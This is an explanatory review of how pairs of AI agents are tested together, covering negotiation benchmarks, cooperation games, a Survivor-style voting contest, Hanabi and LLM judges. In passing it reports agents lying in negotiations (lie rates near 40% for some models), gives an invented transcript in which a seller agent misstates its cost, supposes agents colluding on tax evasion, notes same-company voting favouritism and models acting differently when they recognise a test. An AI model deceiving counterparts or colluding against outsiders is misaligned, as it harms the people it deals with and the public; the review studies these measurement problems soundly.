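# Standard protocols for testing how pairs of AI systems interact, and why none has been agreed

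## What it means to test two AI systems together

Testing two AI systems together means giving them a shared task, letting each respond to what the other writes or does, and measuring the result. The two may bargain over a price, one may check the other's work, or one may hand a job to the other. Most AI evaluation is simpler, with an evaluator giving a task to a single system and grading its answer.

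Businesses already let AI systems deal with one another. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, give the example of Walmart, which uses negotiating software built on large language models (LLMs, programs trained to produce text) for minor contracts with thousands of suppliers. Systems also interact without anyone planning it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. Researchers have begun to study pairs of systems, but each team writes its own rules, which makes their results hard to combine.

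### The parts of a pair test

Say a shopper wants a laptop that retails for $1,000. Her software agent may spend up to a budget she sets. The shop's agent knows that the laptop cost the shop $700 and should not sell below that. The two exchange messages until they agree on a price or give up. Shenzhe Zhu, Jiao Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, tested this setup with real products and nine models, varying the budget from 20% above the retail price down to 20% below the wholesale cost. At the bottom of that range ($560 for the laptop), the only correct result is no deal.

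Each agent is built on a model, a trained AI system at a stated version, such as GPT-5.2, that takes in text and puts out text. A model cannot haggle without software that tells it that it is the buyer, shows it the earlier offers and sends its replies to the other side. This software, called the scaffold, supplies prompts, memory, tools and the order of steps. The model and scaffold together make up the agent, and Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that any test of an agent measures the two working together. If the shopper's agent overpays, the model may have bargained badly, or the scaffold may have dropped the shop's earlier, lower offer from memory.

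A separate program, the harness, runs the test. It starts both agents, carries messages between them, stops them after a set number of rounds and stores the log. (Anthropic also calls the scaffold an "agent harness", so it pays to check which program a writer means.)

Someone must then decide whether a deal took place, which can be unclear when the buyer writes "that could work if you include the charger". Shenzhe Zhu and colleagues used GPT-4o as a judge, a model that grades what other models did. After each reply from the buyer, it classified the exchange as accept, reject or continue. A negotiation that reached 30 rounds without a verdict of accept counted as a rejection.

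A pair is two agents in stated roles, so GPT-5.2 selling to Gemini-3-Pro is a different pair from Gemini-3-Pro selling to GPT-5.2. A test is called self-play when both agents use the same model and cross-play when they use different ones. Davidson, Veselovsky and colleagues at EPFL, a Swiss technical university, used both in an early negotiation benchmark, *Evaluating Language Model Agency through Negotiations* (2024).

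In a pipeline, each model's output becomes the next model's input, without any back-and-forth. Suppose that after the sale one model turns the conversation into a purchase order, and another checks that order against the budget. If the first model writes the wrong price in the order, the second will use that wrong price in its check.

### Why separate scores do not settle the joint result

Testing each agent alone would save a lot of work if the results predicted how any two would interact. Liang and Xu's experiment helps show how far they do. A seller makes goods at a cost of 30 a unit, and a buyer, who privately knows whether demand is high or low, resells them at 60. The two bargain for up to ten rounds over a quantity and a total payment. The measure of interest is how they divide the surplus, meaning the joint profit the deal creates.

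The table shows the percentage of the surplus that the seller keeps, using the study's strongest model from each of three companies. On the diagonal, each model is paired with itself. Most entries are 100 minus the buyer's share that Liang and Xu report. The entry for GPT-5.2 selling to Qwen3-Max is calculated from the gap they report between that pairing and the same pairing with the roles swapped.

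| Seller | Buyer: GPT-5.2 | Buyer: Gemini-3-Pro | Buyer: Qwen3-Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 62.1 | 45.7 | 40.9 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.0 | 46.1 | 38.8 |
| Qwen3-Max | 33.6 | 21.0 | 8.6 |

A shop that had tested GPT-5.2 as a seller only against itself would expect to keep about 62% of the surplus. With the same seller, it would keep about 46% against a Gemini-3-Pro buyer and about 41% against a Qwen3-Max buyer.

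Self-play is misleading here because it mixes a model's strength as a seller with its strength as a buyer. Gemini-3-Pro splits the surplus almost evenly with itself, which could happen whether it was strong in both roles or weak in both. The EPFL group had the same problem in games of pure conflict, where every model's average share in self-play is one half, so it reported how often the agents completed a deal.

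Cross-play averages can mislead when used to compare models, because they leave out each model's games against itself and so cover different opponents. Liang and Xu describe Gemini-3-Pro as the strongest of the three in mixed pairings, with an average of 66.7% of the surplus as a buyer. The same average for Qwen3-Max comes to about 60%. Yet in the table, Qwen3-Max gets a larger share than Gemini-3-Pro does from every seller, including Gemini-3-Pro itself. Gemini-3-Pro has the higher average because its average includes buying from Qwen3-Max, by far the softest seller, and Qwen3-Max's does not.

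Liang and Xu conclude that a model's bargaining advantage is "relational, not intrinsic". That seems right as a warning about self-play, but a little too strong as a description of the table. Each of the nine entries can be estimated to within three points by adding the seller's average across the three buyers to the average that sellers keep against that buyer, then subtracting the average of the whole table. For GPT-5.2 selling to Gemini-3-Pro, this gives 49.6 + 37.6 − 39.3 = 47.9, against a measured 45.7. The difference, about −2, is the interaction effect, the part of a pair's result that the two models' average effects do not predict. In this experiment, changing the partner affects the result a great deal, but by a similar amount for every model.

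A test of three models bargaining over one kind of contract cannot show whether that holds elsewhere. There are reasons to expect larger interaction effects when agents must work together. The EPFL group saw models copy each other's behaviour. Models with poor self-play results on measures such as obeying a word limit improved when they interacted with different models, while the better ones got worse. The models were of the Claude-2 and GPT-4 generation, so the finding is only a hint. *Sanzaru* (2026), a benchmark in which teams of agents must work out how to communicate, suggests another mechanism. Different models may bring different conventions, which would make it harder to agree on a shared one. The study could not test this because cost limited it to teams of identical models.

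Cecilia Elena Tilli raises a more basic objection in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*. She doubts that staged encounters, specifically classic games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, are good evidence about real ones. Results vary widely with the wording, the games probably appear in the training data, and a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. She would rather measure properties of individual agents, such as whether an agent keeps a commitment even to its own disadvantage, and use whole scenarios to check predictions based on those properties. The near-additive table gives her some support, since a strength for each model in each role explains much of the results. But those strengths came from encounters, not from tests of one model alone. Tilli also notes that an agent may show a property in one group and not in another, so her approach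 still needs pair tests, though perhaps fewer of them.

### Three meanings of "protocol"

The split depends only partly on the models. Liang and Xu also told each agent how fast a deal loses value with delay, for itself and for the other side. Buyers in the mixed pairings took 80.6% of the surplus when those numbers favoured the buyer and 46.1% when they favoured the seller. That gap is nearly twice the largest gap from swapping two models' roles. A result for a pair therefore means little without the rules that produced it. Such rules are usually called a "protocol", though the word already has other uses.

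Engineers usually use "agent protocol" to mean a message format that lets, for example, one company's buying agent communicate with another company's selling agent. *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (2026) compares nine of these formats and finds no universally accepted standard. A common format may allow two such agents to negotiate the sale of a laptop, but it does not specify what instructions they get, how long they may talk or who decides whether they have agreed.

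Writers also use "protocol" for the rules of a particular benchmark, meaning a set of tasks with its own scoring. The two negotiation studies above use very different protocols in this sense. Shenzhe Zhu and colleagues always let the buyer open, allow 30 rounds, have a judge decide the outcome and measure the discount from the retail price. Liang and Xu have each side open half of the games, allow ten rounds, require a formal signal of acceptance and measure how the surplus is divided. Both designs are reasonable, but a seller's scores from the two are not directly comparable.

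An evaluation protocol is more general. It is a set of written rules that independent teams can follow to run, grade and report a test, and so reproduce each other's results. Pair testing lacks such a protocol. The definition with the most official backing comes from *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union. The guide defines an evaluation protocol as "the full set of operational procedures carried out during an evaluation", including the choice of test items, the format of the prompts, the way the evaluator queries the model and the scoring.

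Under the guide's approach to comparability, scoring should always be the same for every model. Prompts and settings can differ, because evaluators have to adjust them to each model to find out the most it can do, a practice known as elicitation. This is manageable when testing one model but awkward with two, because each agent is part of the other's test conditions. If an evaluator tunes the buyer's prompt until the buyer bargains well, the seller faces a harder test even though its own prompt and settings haven't changed.

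So a team has to state exactly what it is testing. Pengyu Zhu, Li Sun and colleagues (2026) make this argument for single agents in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*. Suppose two models score 62 and 58 on the same benchmark. If both ran in the same scaffold, the gap is evidence about the models under that scaffold. If each ran in a scaffold tuned for it, the gap is evidence about two complete agents, and nobody can tell how much of it comes from the models. Zhu, Sun and colleagues want every evaluator to state which components are part of the system being tested, which are held fixed and which are deliberately varied.

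Testing a pair adds the partner to that list. A shop choosing a model to sell laptops would test each candidate against the same buyers. Someone who wants to know whether two particular agents will reach sound deals with each other is testing the pair itself. The same logs can serve both purposes, but only if the rules specified beforehand what would stay constant.

It is also harder to tell what caused a result when several agents work together. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists possible reasons why a group of agents might outperform a single one: the collaboration itself, the rules for coordinating the agents, the prompts that assign their roles, or just the extra computation they use. An evaluator cannot separate these causes afterwards if nobody recorded them.

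### When a standard exists

A protocol can fairly be called a standard if it meets three conditions. Its rules must be written down in enough detail for a stranger to run the evaluation. More than one independent team must have used it. Different teams' results must also be comparable. For example, if two teams both run GPT-5.2 as seller against Gemini-3-Pro as buyer, the seller's share should be the same, apart from random variation.

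The last part is the hardest to meet. Two teams can download the same code and still get different numbers because one used a newer version of the judge. Their results may also differ if they use the same name for their tests but each write the missing prompts themselves.

Several proposals meet part of the test. The International Network's guide is written down and has government backing, but it puts evaluations of agents outside its scope, though it says many of its practices also apply to them. It also gives advice on how to design a protocol, so two teams could follow it faithfully and end up with different protocols. The US standards agency NIST has drafted a document, AI 800-2, that covers agent systems. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the notice that invited comments on the draft until 31 March 2026, says that consistent practices for valid and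 reproducible evaluation "are only beginning to emerge". That statement refers to AI evaluation generally, which usually tests one system at a time.

Research groups have approached the problem through software. *UniACE* (2026) runs different agent benchmarks in one fixed harness with one scoring scheme, and lets users change the models or the arrangement of agents without changing anything else. This is closer to a procedure that someone outside the project could run. It would meet all the criteria for a pair-testing protocol once independent teams had tested the same pairs with it and got matching scores. The EPFL group released its negotiation code and thousands of transcripts, and warned that each model probably has a set of prompts that would suit it better than the shared one.

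By early October 2026 no protocol for pairs had visibly passed all three parts, though a single publication could change that.

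## What existing studies of model pairs measured

Researchers have recorded tens of thousands of encounters between AI models in haggling, card games, the standard games of experimental economics and a contest modelled on the television show *Survivor*. Most of the evidence comes from five studies published in 2025 and 2026. Each is informative on its own, though some headline numbers describe pairs less directly than they appear to. The results don't form a single body of evidence, because no two studies used the same combination of task, partners and measure of success.

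### How readily models cooperate

The largest study is mostly about cooperation. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers in 38 games, at a total cost of $1,950.

The best known of these games is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. In Affonso's standard version, each player earns 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 points and the other player earns 0. Defecting therefore earns more points whatever the other player does, yet both players earn less if they both defect than if they both cooperate. The models played ten rounds against the same partner. Before each round, the prompt repeated the rules, listed every earlier move and gave the total number of rounds. Neutral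 letters such as J and F stood for the two options so that the word "cooperate" could not influence the choice.

The models behaved similarly in games of competition and coordination, but differed in games where a player gives up some payoff by cooperating. GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 71.5%. People cooperate about 37% of the time in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, according to a review that Affonso cites. The paper's main figure labels the two models' percentages as prisoner's dilemma rates, but its supplementary table defines each as an average over ten cooperation games. Four of these are versions of the prisoner's dilemma, and the others include paying into a common fund and splitting a restaurant bill.

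Affonso concludes that a model's developer predicts its cooperation better than its size or generation does. This fits Anthropic fairly well, since its four larger models all cooperate between 69.0% and 71.5% of the time and its two small ones close to 40%. But OpenAI's eight models range from 1.5% to 53.7% and Google's six from 8.3% to 56.8%, so knowing that either company made a model does little to predict its cooperation. The version matters much more. In OpenAI's Mini line, cooperation fell from 50.3% (GPT-4o Mini) to 38.5% (GPT-4.1 Mini) and then 6.3% (GPT-5 Mini). In Google's Flash line, it rose from 8.3% (version 2.0) to 28.5% (2.5) and then 56.8% (3).

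The models also played in different ways that these averages don't show. The table shows how often, in percent, each of five models cooperated after its partner cooperated or defected in the previous round, and how often it cooperated in the last two rounds.

| Model | After partner cooperated | After partner defected | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 55.6 | 56.9 |
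| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.7 | 8.8 | 60.9 | 32.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5 | 2.8 | 54.1 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2 | 1.5 | 47.1 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 0.5 |

Four of the five mostly returned what they got, while GPT-5 Nano defected almost regardless. (One model outside the table, LLaMA 3.3 70B, did the reverse of reciprocating. It cooperated 14.3% of the time after cooperation and 22.2% after defection.)

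Nobody can retaliate after the last round, so a player who cooperates only to avoid retaliation should defect in it. Gemini 3 Pro always did, which Affonso interprets as building a reputation and then exploiting it. Opus 4.6 still cooperated in 57% of final rounds, and he suggests that some Claude models treat cooperation as an end in itself. The table also fits a simpler explanation. Opus 4.6 nearly always repeated its partner's last move, so it would usually cooperate in round ten if its partner had cooperated in round nine. Affonso acknowledges that these models may not reason backwards from the end of the game. Sonnet 4.5's drop to 32% also counts against the idea that Anthropic's larger models share a single disposition.

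### The partners behind the percentages

Only 16 of the 25 models, mostly cheaper ones such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 Mini, played one another. They also played themselves and a set of scripted partners, with five trials for every combination of game and opponent. The other nine, which include Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, played only scripted partners, with one trial per combination. Affonso says this was because frontier models cost 10 to 30 times more per trial. His data therefore cannot show how Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 would play together.

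The split also affects the headline comparison. The 71.5% for Opus 4.6 comes entirely from games against scripts, such as one that always cooperates and one that copies its opponent's last move, while the 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano comes from a mix of games against scripts and games against live models.

By Affonso's figures, Opus 4.6's partners had cooperated in the previous round 72% of the time, compared with 50% for the partners of Claude Haiku 4.5, which also faced live models. A rough calculation suggests that if Opus 4.6 had kept its own habits but met Haiku's mix of partner moves, it would have cooperated in about 54% of rounds, and its lead over Haiku would have shrunk from 32 points to 14. The true correction is probably smaller, because a cooperative model draws more cooperation out of its partners, so Opus 4.6's own behavior accounts for part of the 72%. Still, the calculation is a reason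 to be wary of Affonso's suggestion that Anthropic's training makes its more capable models more cooperative. The result at the bottom of the range is more reliable, since GPT-5 Nano barely responded to its partners' moves.

Affonso reports some results for actual pairs. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, cooperative models cooperated less than usual when they were paired with defecting ones. Most models also cooperated at least as much with a copy of themselves as with other models, so self-play would overstate how much they cooperate with others.

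The paper's trial counts disagree. The overall total is 51,906, but the methods section gives 54,560 for the 16-model experiment alone, which may have been the planned number. The supplementary table of models matches the smaller total, with 47,969 trials for the 16 models and 3,937 for the nine. The same table lists between 1,529 and 4,532 trials for each of the 16 models, although they all supposedly played the same games against the same opponents. The table's counts add up to the overall total, so each trial appears under only one of its two players. If the cooperation rates were calculated from the same counts, as their sample sizes suggest, then even models in the same experiment have averages that cover different sets of partners.

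### Same-company pairs and mixed teams

Who made a model's partner might also matter. *Agent Island* (Murphy, 2026) found some evidence of this in 999 games among 49 models. Seven models start each game under labels that hide their identities. In each of five rounds, they talk in private, make speeches and vote one player out. The five eliminated players then choose the winner from the remaining two.

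Murphy looked at final votes where the two finalists came from different companies. A voter was 8.3 percentage points more likely to back a finalist from its own company than voters from other companies were (95% confidence interval 4.7 to 11.8). The estimate accounts for some companies' models being more popular with all voters. The effect was 15.7 points for OpenAI finalists, 10.4 for Google, 7.5 for xAI and 3.7 for Anthropic. Murphy describes it as concentrated among the first three, with nothing detectable for Anthropic, but only the OpenAI estimate is statistically distinguishable from zero by the usual standard.

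An effect of that size could decide games. In an evenly matched final where all five voters and one finalist are OpenAI models, an extra 15.7 points per voter would raise that finalist's chance of winning from 50% to about 78%, assuming independent votes. Most groups of voters are more mixed, so the usual effect will be smaller. The study doesn't establish the cause. The labels hide which company made each model, but voters may have recognised a familiar style, or models with similar training may find the same arguments convincing.

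*LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback* (2025) reports a similar pattern in bargaining. GPT-4o closed deals more often with other GPT models than with non-GPT models in four of five simulated markets. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash closed deals more often within their own series in all five.

Models of the same kind came from the same company in Murphy's study, belonged to the same product series in the bargaining study and were identical in Affonso's self-play study. The outcomes also differed, and no common effect size can be calculated from a vote share, a deal rate and a cooperation rate. A vote for a finalist helps that finalist, whereas a higher rate of closed deals may be good or bad for the buyer, depending on the price. The three results therefore do not show that AI models get on better with their own kind. At most, they are a reason to record the company behind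 every model in a pair.

Mixed teams may also do well. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on Hanabi, a cooperative card game. Players see each other's cards but not their own, and must play cards in the right order using a limited supply of clues about colour and number. The maximum score is 25. Success depends on working out why a teammate gave a clue. Older programs trained specifically for Hanabi scored about 24 in two-player games with copies of themselves, but much less with unfamiliar partners.

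Almost all the games in this study were self-play. The one cross-play test combined xAI's Grok-3-mini with OpenAI's o4-mini, in teams of two to five with exactly one Grok-3-mini. Each model kept written notes from turn to turn. Across team sizes, o4-mini averaged 11.3 with copies of itself and Grok-3-mini averaged 14.9. The mixed teams scored in between. Even when Grok-3-mini took only a fifth of the turns, the mixed team scored about 1.7 points more than an all-o4-mini team.

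This result is mildly encouraging for anyone worried that models from different companies bring clashing conventions. Ramesh and colleagues make a stronger claim in their introduction, that cross-play "reliably falls between" the two self-play scores, but they later call the same result preliminary, which is the better description. It covers only one combination of models, and only the two-player games test a pair, because most players in the larger teams were still copies of o4-mini and could share whatever conventions they had.

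The Hanabi study also shows how much such scores can vary even when the game and the model stay the same. An earlier benchmark, SPIN-Bench, reported a two-player score of 6 out of 25 for DeepSeek R1. Ramesh and colleagues got 14.2 with a simple prompt. They point out that SPIN-Bench does not state how many games it ran or which deck shuffles it used, so nobody can trace the cause of the difference.

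### Two bargaining studies that look alike

Bargaining offers the best chance of comparing results, because two large studies have tested models as both buyers and sellers. Shenzhe Zhu and colleagues had each of nine models negotiate with every model, including itself, in both roles. Each of the 81 combinations ran 250 negotiations, one for each of 50 products at each of five budgets, for a total of 20,250. Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations, also with nine models, but paired models from different companies only when each was its company's top model.

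The two studies seem to agree that the choice of seller affects the outcome more than the choice of buyer. Zhu and colleagues found that with GPT-3.5 as the buyer, the average discount from the retail price varied by 14.9 percentage points depending on which model was selling. With GPT-3.5 as the seller, it varied by only 2.6 points depending on which model was buying, so the choice of seller mattered nearly six times as much. In Liang and Xu's results, changing the model selling to a GPT-5.2 buyer moves the seller's share of the surplus by up to 28.5 points, and changing the model buying from a GPT-5.2 seller moves it by up to 21.2 points, a ratio of only 1.3 to 1.

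The studies can't show that the seller has more influence on the outcome or that newer models have narrowed the gap.

Part of the problem is that the discount is measured in points of the retail price. For the $1,000 laptop that cost the shop $700, 14.9 points is $149, or about half of the $300 margin. If the shop had paid $900, the same $149 would exceed the whole $100 margin. An average discount over many products therefore cannot be converted into a share of the surplus without each product's cost. Even then, the result would be uncertain, because Zhu and colleagues had GPT-4o estimate the wholesale costs.

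The seller's role also differs between the two studies. In Zhu and colleagues' study, the seller has the advantage of private knowledge about costs, while in Liang and Xu's, the buyer has the advantage of private knowledge about demand. Some of the larger seller effect in the earlier study may therefore come from what the seller knows, regardless of which model plays the role.

A comparison of discounts does not show how many negotiations failed, and a seller can keep its average price high by losing customers. Liang and Xu's agents reached agreement 98.9% of the time, so the split of the surplus describes almost every negotiation, but Zhu and colleagues' sellers differed in how often they closed a sale. GPT-4o-mini made the highest profit per sale but closed few sales. OpenAI's o3 looked like the best negotiator on price, but its deal rate as a seller was below average at every budget.

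The studies also tested different models. Zhu and colleagues' ranges cover nine, from the dated GPT-3.5 to o3, while Liang and Xu's cover three flagships. A range tends to grow with the number and variety of models in it, but that alone wouldn't explain why the buyer's range was so small in the first study.

The two studies mostly agree that a stronger model gets a better deal when the models compared come from the same company. Zhu and colleagues found that larger versions of Qwen2.5 got better prices than smaller ones. When Liang and Xu replaced a GPT-5.2 buyer with the weaker GPT-5-mini, the buyer's share fell from 37.9% to 35.2%. These results agree only in direction, because the studies used different units and rules. Zhu and colleagues also found that stronger models generally get better deals, but Liang and Xu found that capability does not reliably predict the result across companies,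 since their softest seller, Qwen3-Max, is a flagship model.

A new experiment could reveal more than any reanalysis. Zhu and colleagues have published their code, so someone could run it with GPT-5.2, Gemini-3-Pro and Qwen3-Max. If the seller still mattered six times as much as the buyer, the rules of the game would be the likely cause. If the ratio were near 1.3, the choice of models would look more important.

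### Contests that rank one model at a time

Many contests between models, including MathDuels and ZeroSumEval, are designed to rank individual models, not to study pairs. They use results against many opponents to rank a model, much as a chess rating does for a player. Murphy, who also built Agent Island mainly as a ranking, notes that this has advantages over a fixed list of questions, because opponents adapt, so a model cannot memorise the answers, and a better model can always beat the current leader.

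His scoring method shows what a ranking leaves out. It gives each model one skill number, and a model's chance of winning a game is its own number divided by the sum for all the players:

P(model i wins) = λᵢ / (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ₇)

GPT-5.5 has an average skill of 5.64 and GPT-5.2 has 3.10, so the method predicts that GPT-5.5 would win about 64% of contests between the two. No such two-player contest took place. The prediction assumes that a model's skill is the same whoever it faces, so it cannot account for interaction effects.

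Murphy writes that voters' preference for finalists from their own company calls his scoring model into question, because it makes a player's chances depend partly on who else is in the game. He has published the logs, so other researchers can study who supported whom. Any ranking contest can likewise serve as a study of pairs, provided its organisers release the result of every match with both models' names, not just the league table.

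### The five studies side by side

o4-mini played in at least three of the five studies. It was among the three best at haggling of the nine models Zhu and colleagues tested. In Hanabi it was the weaker model in the mixed team. In Agent Island it came 47th out of 49 and won none of its 30 games, many of them against newer models. The table below shows why these results can't sensibly be averaged into a score for o4-mini as a partner. In the table, "budget" means the limits on how long the models could play or think, and the Hanabi column describes the cross-play test unless otherwise noted.

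| | Affonso | Murphy | Ramesh and colleagues | Zhu and colleagues | Liang and Xu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 25, of which 16 met each other and 9 met only scripts | 49 | Grok-3-mini with o4-mini (17 models in self-play) | 9, in every combination | 9, with only the flagships crossing companies |
| Roles | Identical in the prisoner's dilemma, different in some other games | Seven rivals, then two finalists and five voters | Teammates in groups of two to five | Buyer and seller | Buyer and seller |
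| Prompts | Rules, past moves and a question, with neutral option names | Requests for private messages, speeches and votes | Game state plus the player's own notes | Background, goal, limits and conduct for each role | Profit formulas and probabilities, with no advice on what to offer |
| Scaffold | Supplies the full history every round | Has each player update a memory after every round | Carries notes from one turn to the next | Alternates messages, with GPT-4o extracting the latest price | Alternates offers, with few added safeguards |
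| Budget | Usually 10 rounds; 4,096 output tokens, or 16,384 for reasoning models | Five eliminations and a final vote | One full game, at high reasoning effort where available | 30 rounds | 10 rounds |
| Repetitions | Five per combination for the 16 models, one for the 9 | 999 games, from 1 to 289 per model | Ten fixed shuffles per team size in the main tests | 250 negotiations per combination | 9,840 negotiations in total |
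| Outcome | Share of cooperative choices | Winner of the game, and who voted for whom | Team score out of 25 | Discount, profit and deal rate | Surplus created and how the two sides split it |
| Grader | Program that reads the chosen letter | The other models' votes | Rules of the game | GPT-4o | Formal acceptance, then the profit formulas |

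## Choosing an outcome and grading it

Evaluators can grade a negotiation on the joint result, each side's share of it, harm to someone outside the deal, or the agents' conduct along the way. A protocol has to specify which one to grade. Otherwise, two evaluators can agree on everything that happened in the same transcripts and still rank the pairs in opposite orders.

### Two deals and several winners

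Suppose the shop that paid $700 for the $1,000 laptop also offers a three-year warranty, which costs it $50. The buyer values the laptop alone at $1,000 and the warranty at $150.

In an invented transcript, the buyer in Pair A opens at $850. The seller falsely claims that the shop paid $880 for the laptop and asks for $1,000. The buyer mentions that its owner broke the last two laptops. The seller offers to include the warranty for a total of $1,050, and the buyer accepts. Pair B starts from the same offer, but neither agent lies or mentions a warranty, and they settle on the laptop alone for $850.

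| Outcome | Pair A | Pair B |
|---|---|---|
| Joint gain | $400 | $300 |
| Seller's gain | $300 | $150 |
| Buyer's gain | $100 | $150 |
| False statements | 1 | 0 |

Pair A has the higher joint gain because it found a trade that made the whole deal more valuable. An evaluator who cares about the buyer or about honesty would prefer Pair B. Neither column measures harm to outsiders. If Pair A had also agreed to record the warranty as a gift to save sales tax, both agents' gains could rise while the public lost money. To count that loss, an evaluator has to define a separate score for the third party before the test starts.

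*PieArena* (Chris Zhu, Sasha Cui and colleagues, 2026; a different group from Shenzhe Zhu's) is a benchmark built on negotiation exercises from a business school, and it measures several of these outcomes side by side. Its "total pie" is the joint surplus beyond what each side would get by walking away. Pair A reached the largest possible pie, with 75% going to the seller. Pair B reached three quarters of that maximum and split it evenly. If the agents walk away, each side's share is undefined, so a protocol that ranks by share also needs a rule for failed negotiations.

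The choice of outcome matters for real models too. When two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 negotiated a job offer, they averaged 80.0% of the largest possible joint value, significantly less than the 87.4% that pairs of business students reached. GPT-5 averaged 96.0%. Yet Chris Zhu and colleagues count Opus 4.5 among the frontier models when different models compete for shares in negotiations over several issues. These results aren't fully comparable, since the competitive games used different scenarios and partners. On a third measure, conduct, judges found lies at rates of about 40% for Gemini-3-Pro and 34% for GPT-5.2, while the rates for xAI's models were in the single digits or low double digits.

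The choice of main outcome depends on who will use the result. A shop choosing an AI seller cares about its own gain, while a marketplace that hosts both sides has more reason to care about joint gain and lies. A shared protocol could record all of these outcomes, provided each study names its main one in advance. Otherwise a team can run the test first and then report whichever outcome favours the model it prefers.

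### Properties or whole scenarios

All of these outcomes come from staged encounters. In her proposal for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Tilli would instead measure properties of single agents. She groups these into five clusters: what motivates an agent, how well it models itself and others, how it communicates and keeps commitments, how it handles social norms, and how well it reasons strategically. She doesn't sort the properties into good and bad, because whether one is good depends on the agent's other properties and on where the agent is deployed. She also separates what an agent can do from what it tends to do; an agent may be able to deceive others but rarely try to.

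Her best argument for examining an agent's reasoning as well as the outcome is that an agent may cooperate in a test because it failed to notice that it could gain by defecting. A scenario score counts this as cooperation, but a more capable successor might defect. A test of the agent's reasoning could show why it cooperated.

A scenario test can predict how the same two agents will do in similar encounters under similar rules. It reveals little about the reasons for their results, and so little about how they would do with new partners. Researchers could in principle use a property of the agents to predict how untested pairs will do, but they would need two kinds of evidence, which Tilli lists separately: that the property affects outcomes, and that a given agent has it. As evidence that a property affects outcomes, she cites an experiment in which agents that considered the question "What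 if everybody does that?" reached more sustainable outcomes. As evidence that an agent has a property, she cites a set of questions that tests how models reason about difficult decisions. The experiment and the questions concern different properties, so combining them doesn't predict anything about a pair.

An evaluator could test whether a system's tendency to keep commitments, even when doing so puts it at a disadvantage, predicts the deals it makes. The evaluator could measure this tendency in tasks with one agent, record predictions for untested pairs, then run those pairs and compare the results. The predictions would have to be more accurate than a simpler forecast based on general ability, since newer models might both keep more promises and strike better deals. The evaluator should then change only this tendency, for instance through instructions, and see whether the deals change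 too.

There is some evidence that gaps in a model's knowledge exposed by one partner help predict its failures with another. In *LivingArena*, Chen, Tu and colleagues (2026) ran a tournament in which models wrote test questions for one another. They used the first two games between each pair to find subjects where a model had made a mistake, and the last two to see whether the weakness came back. On questions from a different opponent, models failed 18.3% of the time in subjects where they had already made a mistake and 3.6% of the time elsewhere. Honesty and generosity may carry over less well, so until someone shows otherwise, a protocol for pairs has to grade encounters rather than individual models.

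### Rules, people and judges

A program can grade some outcomes directly from the logs. In *PieArena*, both agents finish by submitting the agreed terms in a fixed format, and the software checks that the two versions match and converts them into payoffs. Two teams that run the same code on the same log will get the same result, which no other grading method guarantees.

Conduct is harder to grade. A program can be given the laptop's true cost of $700, but it also has to recognise that "we're barely covering our $880" is a claim about cost. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) sensibly fixes the facts beforehand and has a model judge only whether an agent's statements contradict them. To serve as judge, a model had to agree with human labels on two sets of 30 items at a Cohen's kappa of at least 0.70, and people could reject no more than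 15% of its accusations of lying. Only GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 passed.

Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement chance would produce. It is stricter than percentage agreement. If two raters each call 80% of statements honest, they will agree on 68% of them by chance, so 84% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.5.

Human raters are the usual reference, but they are slow and they disagree. In *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning, the highest and lowest marks that reviewers gave the same answer were 23.9 points apart on average. A single judge model is much cheaper, but its verdict can depend on the order in which it sees the answers. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) showed judge models two answers and then the same two in the opposite order. The winner changed in 55.4% of cases, and in 78.8% when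 Google's Gemma 2 was the judge.

Random error alone can't explain Gemma's figure. If a judge picks the answer it prefers with probability p each time, independently, its two verdicts conflict with probability 2p(1 − p), which never exceeds one half. The order of the answers must have influenced Gemma, which mostly chose whichever came first. A judge that compares a buyer's conduct with a seller's could also be swayed by whose record it reads first.

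### How LivingArena uses a panel

Using several judges should be safer than using one. Chen and colleagues give an unusually complete account of how to do it. In their study, ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek competed over 3,600 rounds. The three judges, Kimi-K2.6, MiniMax-M2.7 and GLM-5.2, came from companies with no model in the contest.

In each round, the questioner reads the record of earlier rounds and submits a question, a reference answer and a method for checking that answer. The judges vote on whether the question has one clear answer and whether the reference answer is right. They are told to reject a question when in doubt, and one vote against is enough. The questioner loses a point for a rejected question, and the other model never sees it.

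If all three judges accept, the answerer receives the question without the reference answer and replies. The judges compare the reply with the reference and decide by majority vote whether it is correct. A correct reply earns the answerer one point. A wrong reply earns the questioner at most one point, with less for repeated successes in the same subject during the first eight rounds. The models swap roles after ten rounds.

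Letting any judge block a question makes sense because one bad question spoils a whole round. If correct answers also needed unanimous votes, one erratic judge could lower a good answerer's score. Scoring answers and questions separately reveals differences that a joint score would hide. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 91.3% of its questions correctly, but the judges rejected 30.0% of the questions it wrote.

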